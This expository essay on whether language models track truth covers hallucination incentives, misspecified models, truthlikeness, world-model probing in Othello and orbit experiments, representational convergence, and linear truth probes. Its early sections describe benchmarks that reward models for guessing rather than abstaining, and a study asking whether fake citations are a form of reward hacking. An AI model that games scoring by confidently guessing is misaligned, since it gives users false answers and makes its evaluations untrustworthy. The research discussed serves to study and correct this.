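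To see why the result holds, suppose the sorter wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the training data. A calibrated model must then produce texts the sorter would reject about 10% of the time. Each of these texts has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. When errors far outnumber valid texts, as with the 364 wrong dates for each person's birthday, nearly all of that 10% must be errors.

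True statements about birthdays are hard to tell from false ones because birthdays follow no pattern. Alan Turing found that the share of observations occurring only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears just once, then about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthday the corpus never gives. A model that imitates the corpus states dates for these people as readily as for others, and is nearly always wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their exact bound subtracts some small terms, and guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times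 in the training text.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict the text very badly. Later training could teach a model to give that answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 - t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.6 - 0.4 × 3 = -0.6, so it does better to abstain.

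In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the questions stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the same method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

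### Can incentives remove the errors?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that hallucination comes from the design of transformers, which incentives cannot change. They argue that a transformer must produce some continuation, and that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text rather than the network's knowledge. They report that an external checker prevented all false answers in their tests by blocking any answer it could not validate against a structured store of facts.

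A model that must always produce a continuation can still produce "I don't know", and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that it can learn to do so. Their better point is that the model also needs some way to detect when it should. The success of an external checker doesn't show that networks lack such a signal internally, and the 2026 experiment gives some reason to think they have one, since asking a model twice and comparing its answers removed many errors without consulting any outside source.

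Critics also disagree about whether some hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that tests reward guessing but holds that fundamental limits and flawed data would guarantee some errors regardless. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) agrees that abstaining can prevent hallucination, but shows that a system may have to leave a great many questions unanswered to guarantee that the answers it does give are correct.

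The incentive explanation also needs more evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes but do not separate the two experimentally.

The assumption in the first step of the argument matters most for the question of truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as anything the source of the training documents can produce, with no separate notion of truth. In that framework, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would be a fact for a model trained on the invented corpus. The 2025 version allows facts to be about the world, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors about them. Its theorem therefore explains how a model can be less truthful than its training text, but not how it could be more truthful.

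### Fitting a family with no true member

Statisticians have long studied another assumption, that some setting of a model's parameters is the true one. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest log loss. If the data come from one member of the family of models, then under standard conditions the estimates approach that member's parameters as the data grow. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982), Halbert White showed that when the family has no true member, the estimates still converge to the member with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the distribution that produced the data. In a review of White's later book, Cosma Shalizi describes the change as asking for the best approximation to the truth instead of the truth.

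The mountain air shows how strange the best approximation can be. Suppose the air cools by exactly 6.5 degrees per kilometre up to 11 km and stays at -56.5 degrees above that. We fit a straight line to a huge number of readings, spread evenly from the ground to 22 km. Least squares amounts to maximum likelihood if we assume that readings scatter around the line in a bell curve of fixed width. The fitted line approaches

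T = -2.875 - 3.25h.

At ground level this is almost 18 degrees too cold. The air cools by 6.5 degrees per kilometre below 11 km and not at all above, so 3.25 isn't the cooling rate at any height. More readings only make the estimate of -3.25 more stable. White also found that the standard statistical tests are invalid for misspecified models, so a narrow margin of error around -3.25 could be wrong.

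If we had taken readings only up to 11 km, the same procedure would have given 15 and -6.5, so the limit depends on where we measure as well as on the air. For a misspecified model, "the true parameters" can only mean the parameters of the family's nearest member, for a given spread of inputs and measure of nearness. Econometricians call these parameters pseudo-true. They can still support a true claim. Here, 3.25 degrees per kilometre happens to be the average cooling over the whole 22 km.

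### Popper's definition of nearness

Philosophers have tried to define nearness to the truth without reference to a statistical family. Karl Popper wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity may be false and still be a better approximation to the truth than Newton's (quoted in Johansson, 2016, *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*). He also said that the idea matters most for theories that we know can only be approximations (quoted in *Popper on verisimilitude*, 2013), a remark that suits fitted models particularly well.

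The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates nearness to the truth with the number of planets, which is eight. Nine and nine billion are both wrong, but nine is much closer. On Popper's definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, B has all of A's false ones, and either A has a true consequence that B lacks or B has a false one that A lacks.

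In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can meet this condition when compared with another. Suppose A is false, and let f be one of its false consequences.

- If A has a true consequence t that B lacks, then A also entails "t and f". This is false, and B does not entail it, since B would then entail t. So A has gained a falsehood as well.
- If B has a false consequence g that A lacks, then B also entails "if f, then g", which logicians count as true because f is false. A does not entail it, since together with f it would give g. So A has lost a truth as well.

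For example, "there are nine planets" entails the truth that there are fewer than a hundred planets, and "there are nine billion planets" does not. But the first claim also entails a falsehood that the second does not, that there are nine planets and fewer than a hundred, so Popper's definition cannot rank the first claim as closer to the truth.

Popper considered comparing theories only by their true consequences. Strengthening a false theory would then always bring it closer to the truth, however absurd the addition. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer than "there are nine planets", because it entails everything the shorter claim does and more.

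### Hot, rainy and windy

Tichý proposed counting a theory's mistakes about basic features instead of all its consequences. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The theory that it is cold, rainy and windy contains one mistake, and seems clearly closer to the truth than the theory that it is cold, dry and still, which contains three.

Miller objected that the ranking depends on the choice of words. We can call the weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is hot, rainy and windy, and vice versa. In these terms, the actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

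| Theory | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | In the new vocabulary | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The theory that was closer to the truth is now further from it, although neither the theories nor the weather has changed. Logic gives no reason to treat "Minnesotan" as an artificial compound and "rainy" as a real feature, because someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan".

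The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Some philosophers hold that "rainy" names a genuine feature of the world and "Minnesotan" does not. This would restore a single ranking, but we would need a way to tell which features are genuine, perhaps by checking which ones enter into causes and effects. Others deny that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In their view, a possible state of the weather is partly defined by which other states are one change away, and those states differ between the two vocabularies. This removes the contradiction but makes it hard to compare theories that start from different basic concepts. The appeal to causes seems more promising for weather, since rain fills rivers whether the day is hot or cold, while Minnesotan weather includes both downpours and drought.

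### Comparing parameters and comparing predictions

Distance between parameter settings has the same fault as counting mistakes. Suppose the true temperature T at height h on the mountain is 15 - 6.5h. The line 17 - 6.5h is two degrees too warm everywhere, while 15 - 6h is right at the bottom but cools too slowly. If we describe each line by its starting temperature and slope, 17 - 6.5h is 2 units from the truth and 15 - 6h is only 0.5 units away.

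We could equally well describe a line by its temperatures at 0 km and 10 km, since two points determine a line. The true line is then (15, -50), the first line is (17, -48), and the second is (15, -45). Their distances from the truth are now 2.8 and 5, so the ranking has reversed. Changing the unit of height could also reverse it. Similarly, reordering a neural network's hidden units can change its parameters greatly without changing the function it computes. Which of two models has parameters closer to the true ones therefore depends on how we choose to write the models down.

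Divergence avoids this problem because it compares the models' predictions. Suppose each line predicts that readings scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree. The divergence at any height is then half the squared gap between the two temperatures. Its average over readings at 0, 1, 2 and 3 km is 2 for the line 17 - 6.5h and 0.44 for 15 - 6h. These figures are the same however we write the lines, and whether we use Fahrenheit or Celsius.

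But the ranking depends on the heights we include. With a reading at every kilometre from 0 to 10, the divergence is still 2 for the line that is too warm, but 4.4 for the line that cools too slowly. Similarly, a language model can have a small average divergence from a corpus and still give terrible answers about a subject that rarely comes up in it.

Divergence also leaves out much of what Tichý wanted to measure. Suppose each of the two weather theories gives its own prediction a probability of 0.93 and each of the other seven combinations 0.01. Both then give the actual weather 0.01, so both have a divergence from the truth of 4.6. Because the theories tie, renaming the combinations cannot reverse their ranking. But divergence does not reflect that cold, rainy and windy weather is more like the actual weather than cold, dry and still weather is. In the temperature example, near misses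 score better than distant ones only because a bell curve already gives nearby temperatures similar probabilities.

The divergence that training reduces is also measured from the data, not the world, so readings from the sun-warmed thermometer would favour the line that is too warm. Divergence compares only predictions, so it is zero between any two networks that always give the same probabilities, even if one uses an internal map of Europe and the other a list of memorised answers.

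## Whether accurate predictions show a true picture of the world

The line T = 15 - 6.5h stays within 0.2 degrees of every reading the climber took on the mountain, but it does not describe how the air behaves higher up. At 20 km it gives -115°C, while the standard atmosphere, a reference profile engineers use for average conditions, gives about -56.5°C.

She could not have determined from her readings which structure was right. The three models below have identical gaps at all four heights, so each has a loss of 0.16.

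| Model | At 1.5 km | At 20 km | At 30 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 - 6.5h | 5.25 | -115 | -180 |
| 15 - 6.5h + 6.5 × max(0, h - 11) | 5.25 | -56.5 | -56.5 |
| 15 - 6.5h + 0.0005 × h(h - 1)(h - 2)(h - 3) | 5.25 | -56.9 | 149 |

The extra term in the last model is zero at 0, 1, 2 and 3 km and never exceeds 0.0005 degrees in between, so no ordinary thermometer could detect it. The model is nearly right at 20 km only because we chose the 0.0005 to give that result, and at 30 km it predicts air hotter than boiling water. A model with the wrong structure can therefore make a correct prediction even far from the data.

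A reading at 15 km would show that the straight-line model has the wrong structure. With a large network, it is much harder to know which further tests would show this, so researchers have also looked inside networks for the right structure.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers who claim to have found such a structure usually call it a world model, but they have often used the term differently. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experimenters can test. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's camera turns the state of a living room into an input for a neural network. The network turns the input into activations, and its later layers turn the activations into motor commands. The activations contain a world model if a simple function of them gives the robot's place on a floor plan.

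In symbols, let w be a state of the world, α(w) the input it produces, and f₁ the part of the network that computes the activations. A world model is a simplified picture M of the world, together with a function g that reads M off the activations and a function φ that gives M directly from the world, such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

The equation need only hold approximately. On its own it is far too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions.

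| Condition | Requirement | Trivial case it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Both g and φ come from restricted classes chosen in advance, such as linear functions for g | Any network at all, since we could pick any g and define φ as whatever results |
| Learned | No equally simple function reads M off the input | A network that passes on what its input already contained |
| Emergent | No equally simple function reads M off the output | A network that contains the mood of a review because its task is to report it |
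| Causal | Some aspect of the output depends on M | Information that the later layers ignore |

The first condition addresses the problem that mappings are easy to construct. The second is hard to meet because a network's input may already contain the model found inside the network. Counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of some geography and social structure, so a network that received such counts could contain the same model without having learned it. A long enough record of a single changing quantity can also contain the full state of the system that produced it. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive observations are enough for a system with n dimensions.

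If g must be linear, the fitted line has no learned world model, because any linear function of its output is also a linear function of the height. The extra unit in the bent model meets both the second and third conditions, because its value, max(0, h - 11), is not a linear function of the height or of the output. A linear function of the output would have to be 0 at every temperature from 15 to -56.5, but the unit's value is 1 at 12 km, where the temperature is still -56.5.

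Li and colleagues illustrate the causal condition with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network generated positive text when the team held that neuron at one and negative text when they held it at zero. The neuron affects the tone of the output but does not determine the next character, so it provides a causal but incomplete model.

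This definition concerns how a network works, not how well it performs. Li and colleagues would not say that a program had a model of noughts and crosses if it played perfectly by looking up positions in a table. Their definition also doesn't require the ability to work out the effects of actions. A network that represents where the vacuum cleaner is can have a world model without representing where the cleaner would end up after turning left.

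### Boards, colours and places

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had earlier taken part in the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's pieces. A small language model called Othello-GPT learned to continue games from lists of moves. Each move names only a square, so the lists never show the board or the colour of a piece. Even so, a non-linear probe could read the state of the board from the network's activations with high accuracy. Changing the board that the activations represented also changed the network's behaviour, at least in some situations.

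Linear probes did poorly, which left room for doubt, because a complicated probe might work out the board on its own instead of reading it from the network. Earlier probes had classified each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) resolved the doubt by showing that the network records whether each piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a linear probe can read this.

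Algebra shows why the choice mattered. Let s be 1 for a piece that belongs to the player about to move and -1 for an opponent's piece, and let t be 1 on black's turns and -1 on white's. A piece is black exactly when s × t = 1. No linear function of s and t equals their product, so a linear probe for "black" can fail even when s can be read from the network's activations. Once the experimenters knew the right description, they could control the network's play accurately by adding vectors to its activations.

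*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and they learned very similar features.

Othello-GPT seems to meet all four conditions. Its representation of the board can be read linearly and affects its moves. The board is also hard to work out from either the input or the output, since the list of moves doesn't record which pieces have flipped and the output is only a set of probabilities for the next move. But Li and colleagues cite careful studies that found the network also relies on various brittle shortcuts. They conclude that an approximate match is evidence for a world model that explains only part of what a network does.

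Experiments on the real world have given less decisive results. Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between colour words and colours in three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). Williams also describes a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked at places and dates in the language models Llama 2 and Pythia. Using linear probes, they could recover the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the activations in certain layers. The activations for events were also arranged in chronological order.

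These results satisfy the first condition, but Li and colleagues doubt that they satisfy the second. If Lisbon and Madrid appear near many of the same words, a linear function of word counts may already place them close together. Running the same probe on a network with random parameters can help check this. If the probe fails there but works on the trained network, it probably relies on processing the network learned in training. A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the location information it contains.

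### Legal turns on an impossible map

Another common way to test for a world model is to check whether a network's outputs are possible, for example by counting how many of its moves are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how badly this can mislead. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move whenever no column is full. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of positions with no full column is

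(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

The program therefore cannot make an illegal move in over 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

Very different game positions can allow the same next moves, so the difference shows only over longer sequences. If a column has room for five more disks in one position and six in another, both positions allow the next disk there, but only the second allows six more. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The first checks that when two sequences lead to the same state, the model allows the same continuations after both. The second checks that when two sequences lead to different states, the model allows some continuation after one that it rules out after the other.

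They applied the tests to transformers trained on routes based on taxi rides in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real rides, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a series of directions such as "East" and "North". The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. After training, nearly 100% of the directions the models predicted were legal, and the models usually found the shortest path between two points. The models' activations also seemed to encode where the taxi was.

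In the new tests, however, the street map that the team reconstructed from each model's outputs looked little like Manhattan. The maps contained flyovers that crossed other streets and streets with physically impossible orientations. The models' route planning also broke down when the team forced detours.

The reconstructed map displays the network's outputs. It shows that the routes do not fit together on a map of the real streets, but it does not prove that the network contains a picture of a flyover. This is compatible with the finding that the activations encode the taxi's location, because a network could encode the location accurately but encode the streets leading away from it poorly. Such a network could have a world model by Li and colleagues' definition, which covers only the current state, and still fail these tests, which also cover what can happen next.

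### How a network extends what it has learned

The detours were informative because they took the models away from familiar routes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general method. It starts from David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem, which implies, roughly, that no learning method beats any other on average if every possible function is equally likely to have produced the data. A method that does well on some functions must therefore do badly on others. A method's inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to settle on when data are scarce. Someone who fits straight lines has a bias towards constant cooling with altitude, which makes predictions better below 11 km and worse above it.

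If a network relies on a world model, it should use that model when it learns something new from a few examples. To test this with Othello, Vafa and colleagues randomly labeled each board position 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 examples, and examined its predictions for other games. They did this 100 times with different labels. One score measured how consistently the network predicted the same label for two move sequences that reached the same board. The other measured how well it distinguished different boards. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative on both measures.

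A transformer trained on a board game ranked a legal move first 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the same network without any training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training had not made it better at treating identical boards alike, and had made it worse at telling different ones apart. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which makes sense for a network whose training depended only on the next move.

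The conflict with the probing results is smaller than it looks, because a network can contain a record of the board and still not rely on it when a small set of examples allows an easier rule. In another test, the networks had to learn whether black or white had more pieces. The transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, so its training had given it usable information about the board.

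### Orbits with and without Newton's law

Astronomers once faced a similar choice between structures. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict its path. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to falling stones and to many other things that do not move in ellipses.

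Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The model predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the other points poorly.

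To find out what law the network was following, if any, Vafa and colleagues trained it on forces from a larger set of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, and got a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. They conclude that the network had learned a collection of shortcuts rather than a single law.

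A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so no one could work out the force from the positions alone. The team allowed for this by revealing the force at two points of each test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. To check that the task was possible, they also gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copied from the most similar examples. With this method's predictions, the regression found Newton's law in all five samples.

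The researchers tried a smaller version of the test on three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained the path of a planet and ten of its 450 force values, which were not labelled as forces. Most of the models' estimates of the other 440 values were poor. The models had surely learned from many texts that state Newton's law, but being able to state a law does not ensure that a model will recognise when it applies.

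A year later, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The tokens' embeddings start out random, so neighbouring intervals are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn which are close together. In the trained network, the best linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and the recovered points of a circular orbit formed a blur. Newton's law depends on the distance between bodies, which a network can hardly compute from such imprecise positions.

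Liu and colleagues instead fed the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but this let small errors build up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network better at handling imperfect inputs. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed it for the force and the shape of the ellipse.

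| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

With a long record, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions it contains the force almost exactly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, for a short time step Δ,

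next position ≈ 2 × current position - previous position + acceleration × Δ²,

and the force on the planet gives its acceleration.

This is a positive result, since the correct law's central quantity appears in a general-purpose network that nobody designed around gravity. But the formula is also a reason for caution, because rearranging it shows that the acceleration is roughly a fixed linear combination of the two input positions and the output. A network that predicts well from two positions is therefore almost certain to contain something close to the force, and Li and colleagues introduced their "learned" and "emergent" conditions to exclude cases that are almost a consequence of the input and the task. The test was also easier than the earlier one, with one planet, one time step and a sun whose mass never changed. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, so they did not show that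 the network would extend Newton's law to a new task, the test that the 2025 network failed.

The network with the longer record predicted more accurately, because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. Anyone who picked the network with the smaller errors would therefore pick the one without Newton's law. But a single planet does move in an ellipse around its sun, so both networks contain a correct structure, and the orbits alone do not determine which structure a network will learn.

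### Agreement between models

If many networks with different designs learn the same structure, that may seem better evidence of a true picture of the world than the accuracy of any one network. Researchers have found surprising similarities between networks that process images and those that process text, and between both and the human brain. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to explain such findings. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real things. According to the hypothesis, pictures and texts are like shadows of one world, and models grow more alike as they improve because they all represent that world more accurately.

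*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, but it cannot see red. A neural network's equivalent limits come from its design, training data and task. The paper proposes that systems resemble each other to the extent that they share such limits.

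| | Platonic hypothesis | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more data and capacity | All systems approach the same representations | Systems become alike only where their data, tasks and designs overlap |
| Differences that remain | Errors without a common pattern | Systematic, and often useful to the system that has them |
| Why image and text models agree | Both approach the same reality | People took the pictures, wrote the texts and chose the tasks |

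Under the Umwelt hypothesis, universal representations are possible but should be exceptions that arise from shared needs. For example, any animal that moves needs to avoid solid obstacles, which sight, touch and echolocation can all detect.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured convergence among language models. The researchers gave each model up to a few dozen descriptions with the matching words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to supply the word "moon". LLaMA3-70B, their main model, gave the exact word in 89% of cases after 24 examples. The researchers then compared how the models arranged the concepts by checking which concepts had similar activations in each model.

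The good models resembled one another, while the weak ones differed in various ways. Models whose arrangement was closer to that of LLaMA3-70B tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.87 for finding words and 0.83 for a range of other language and reasoning tasks. The Platonic hypothesis predicts this result, but so does the Umwelt hypothesis, because all the models learned to predict text that people had written. Comparison with a strong model cannot show whether the shared arrangement is correct or only typical of strong language models.

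The same study also compared the model with people, which gives slightly stronger evidence. Participants had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. LLaMA3-70B's arrangement of objects predicted 52% of their choices, compared with 43% for an older set of word vectors and 33% for guessing. The model had learned from text, while the participants judged pictures, so the agreement holds across two kinds of input. But the texts came from people who see objects much as the participants do, and the arrangement failed to predict nearly half of the choices.

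Bosch and colleagues point to differences that seem systematic. Most image classifiers with ordinary training rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on overall shape. Changing only a network's depth or its random starting values can also produce systematic differences, and better performance does not always make a network more like the brain. Measurements may also exaggerate agreement, because researchers often fit a flexible mapping with many parameters between a network and brain recordings before comparing them.

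This evidence is strong against the claim that present systems have already converged, but weaker against the claim that they would converge with unlimited data and capacity. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can argue that better training would remove texture bias. Bosch and colleagues doubt that all differences would disappear, since a bee with a larger brain and more experience would still not need human representations, but they acknowledge that this is speculative. They propose training models on data and tasks further from human life, such as smell or echolocation. If those models still came to resemble today's image and text models, shared human data would no longer be a good explanation of the resemblance.

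The orbit experiment is a small test that favours the Umwelt hypothesis. Both networks learned from the same kind of orbits, but the one that could use more of the past moved towards ellipses and the other towards forces, so more information did not bring the network closer to Newton's law. An obvious objection is that orbits around one sun are too narrow a range of data, and that representing the force would be more useful if the network also had to predict falling stones and groups of several stars.

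Agreement between systems is good evidence of truth only if they are unlikely to share the same error. Every good model of the invented corpus about Australia's capital will favour "Sydney" over "Canberra", whatever its design. Similarly, two climbers who leave their thermometers in the sun may both arrive at T = 17 - 6.5h and take the match as confirmation. A third person who measured the air temperature by a method that sunlight does not affect could confirm or correct their result much more reliably. To judge agreement between neural networks, we therefore need to know how independent their data and tasks were, and we can't learn that by counting the models that agree.

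### Realist and pragmatist readings

The two hypotheses reflect an older disagreement about what scientific theories achieve. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) defines structural realism as the view that structures exist independently in nature and that science discovers them. Structural idealists hold that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it. When independent models converge on a structure, a structural realist can take this as a sign that the structure is real. She can also point out that Newton's theory kept Kepler's ellipses as a special case, so a structure that had worked survived the change of theory.

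Pragmatists judge a representation by how well it serves the system that uses it. In an example from Bosch and colleagues, a hunting tiger needs to represent where its prey is and how it can respond, and would gain nothing from a simulation of every particle. On this view, neither the ellipse nor the force has to be the single correct picture. The ellipse is better for predicting one planet's motion from noisy observations, and the force may be better for other purposes.

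Bosch and colleagues prefer pragmatism as a guide to research and associate the Platonic hypothesis with realism, but the evidence does not require pairing the views this way. A bee and a person divide up the light from a flower differently, yet both can be right about the flower, because a flower that reflects ultraviolet light can also be red. A realist can accept that every system represents only the part of the world that its senses and needs select, and still ask whether it represents that part correctly. Systematic differences between systems are therefore evidence against a single best representation, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that each system represents something truly.

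Realists and pragmatists disagree about why some structures keep working in new situations. If a second heavy planet is added, the orbits are no longer exact ellipses, so a network that only continues ellipses will go wrong, while one that computes forces could in principle add the new force to the old one. A realist says that the law of force carries over because it matches how the planets actually affect each other. A pragmatist can say that the law is useful for more purposes, but then has to explain why it is useful for purposes nobody had in mind when choosing it. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks with the Newtonian structure will cope better with situations unlike their training data.

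## Whether language models mark statements as true or false

The networks that predicted orbits could not mark statements as true or false, because they never processed any. Language models do process statements, but a model might have accurate information about where Paris is and still have no state that marks "Paris is in Peru" as false.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and uses the tag to help determine its output. They propose to look for it inside the network because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work well on language models. If we offer a person either a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows, we can learn from her choice which she thinks is more likely. A language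 model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can read and change every one of its activations, which they cannot do with a person's brain.

### A direction in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a network produces these invented pairs of activations at the end of four statements.

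| Statement | Truth | Activations | Score, probe trained on the first two | Score, probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (2, 1) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Peru | False | (-2, -1) | -10 | -2 |
| Paris is not in Peru | True | (-2, 1) | -6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (2, -1) | 6 | -2 |

One simple linear probe subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. For the first two statements, this gives the direction (2, 1) - (-2, -1) = (4, 2). A statement's score is the dot product of this direction with the statement's activations, and a positive score counts as "true". The probe correctly classifies the two statements used to build it but misclassifies both statements that contain "not".

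The probe fails because we made the first number positive whenever a statement mentions a city and its own country, and the second positive whenever the statement is true. The two numbers always have the same sign in statements without "not", so the probe combines them. Averaging over all four statements gives (0, 1) - (0, -1) = (0, 2), which puts no weight on the first number and classifies all four correctly.

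A researcher can test whether the network uses this direction by shifting the activations along it. Adding (0, 2) to the activations for "Paris is in Peru" moves them from (-2, -1) to (-2, 1). If the later layers produce the answer "true" whenever the second number is positive, the shift makes the network answer "true". If their output doesn't depend on the second number, the answer stays the same, even though the probe's score has risen from -2 to 2.

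An intervention can succeed with a direction that is only partly about truth, which is a weakness of the test. Adding (4, 2) would also make the second number positive and change the answer, even though a probe with that direction gets every negated statement wrong.

### From numbers to Spanish words

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed that early probes for truth by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell failed on negated statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with sets of short, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, many paired with their opposites. They tested LLaMA-2 models.

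To find which activations to probe, they gave a model the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a true-or-false label. They then copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position at a time. As expected, the label depended on activations at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but it also depended on those at the statement's last word and full stop. They trained their probes on this last group, using statements without any request to judge them.

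Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of the probes' success could come from surface wording by training classifiers on only the words and short runs of letters in the same statements, without a language model. Their accuracy is the minimum a probe has to beat. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters |
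|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish-English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first result is the most impressive because a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers found a direction that also separated correct Spanish translations from incorrect ones.

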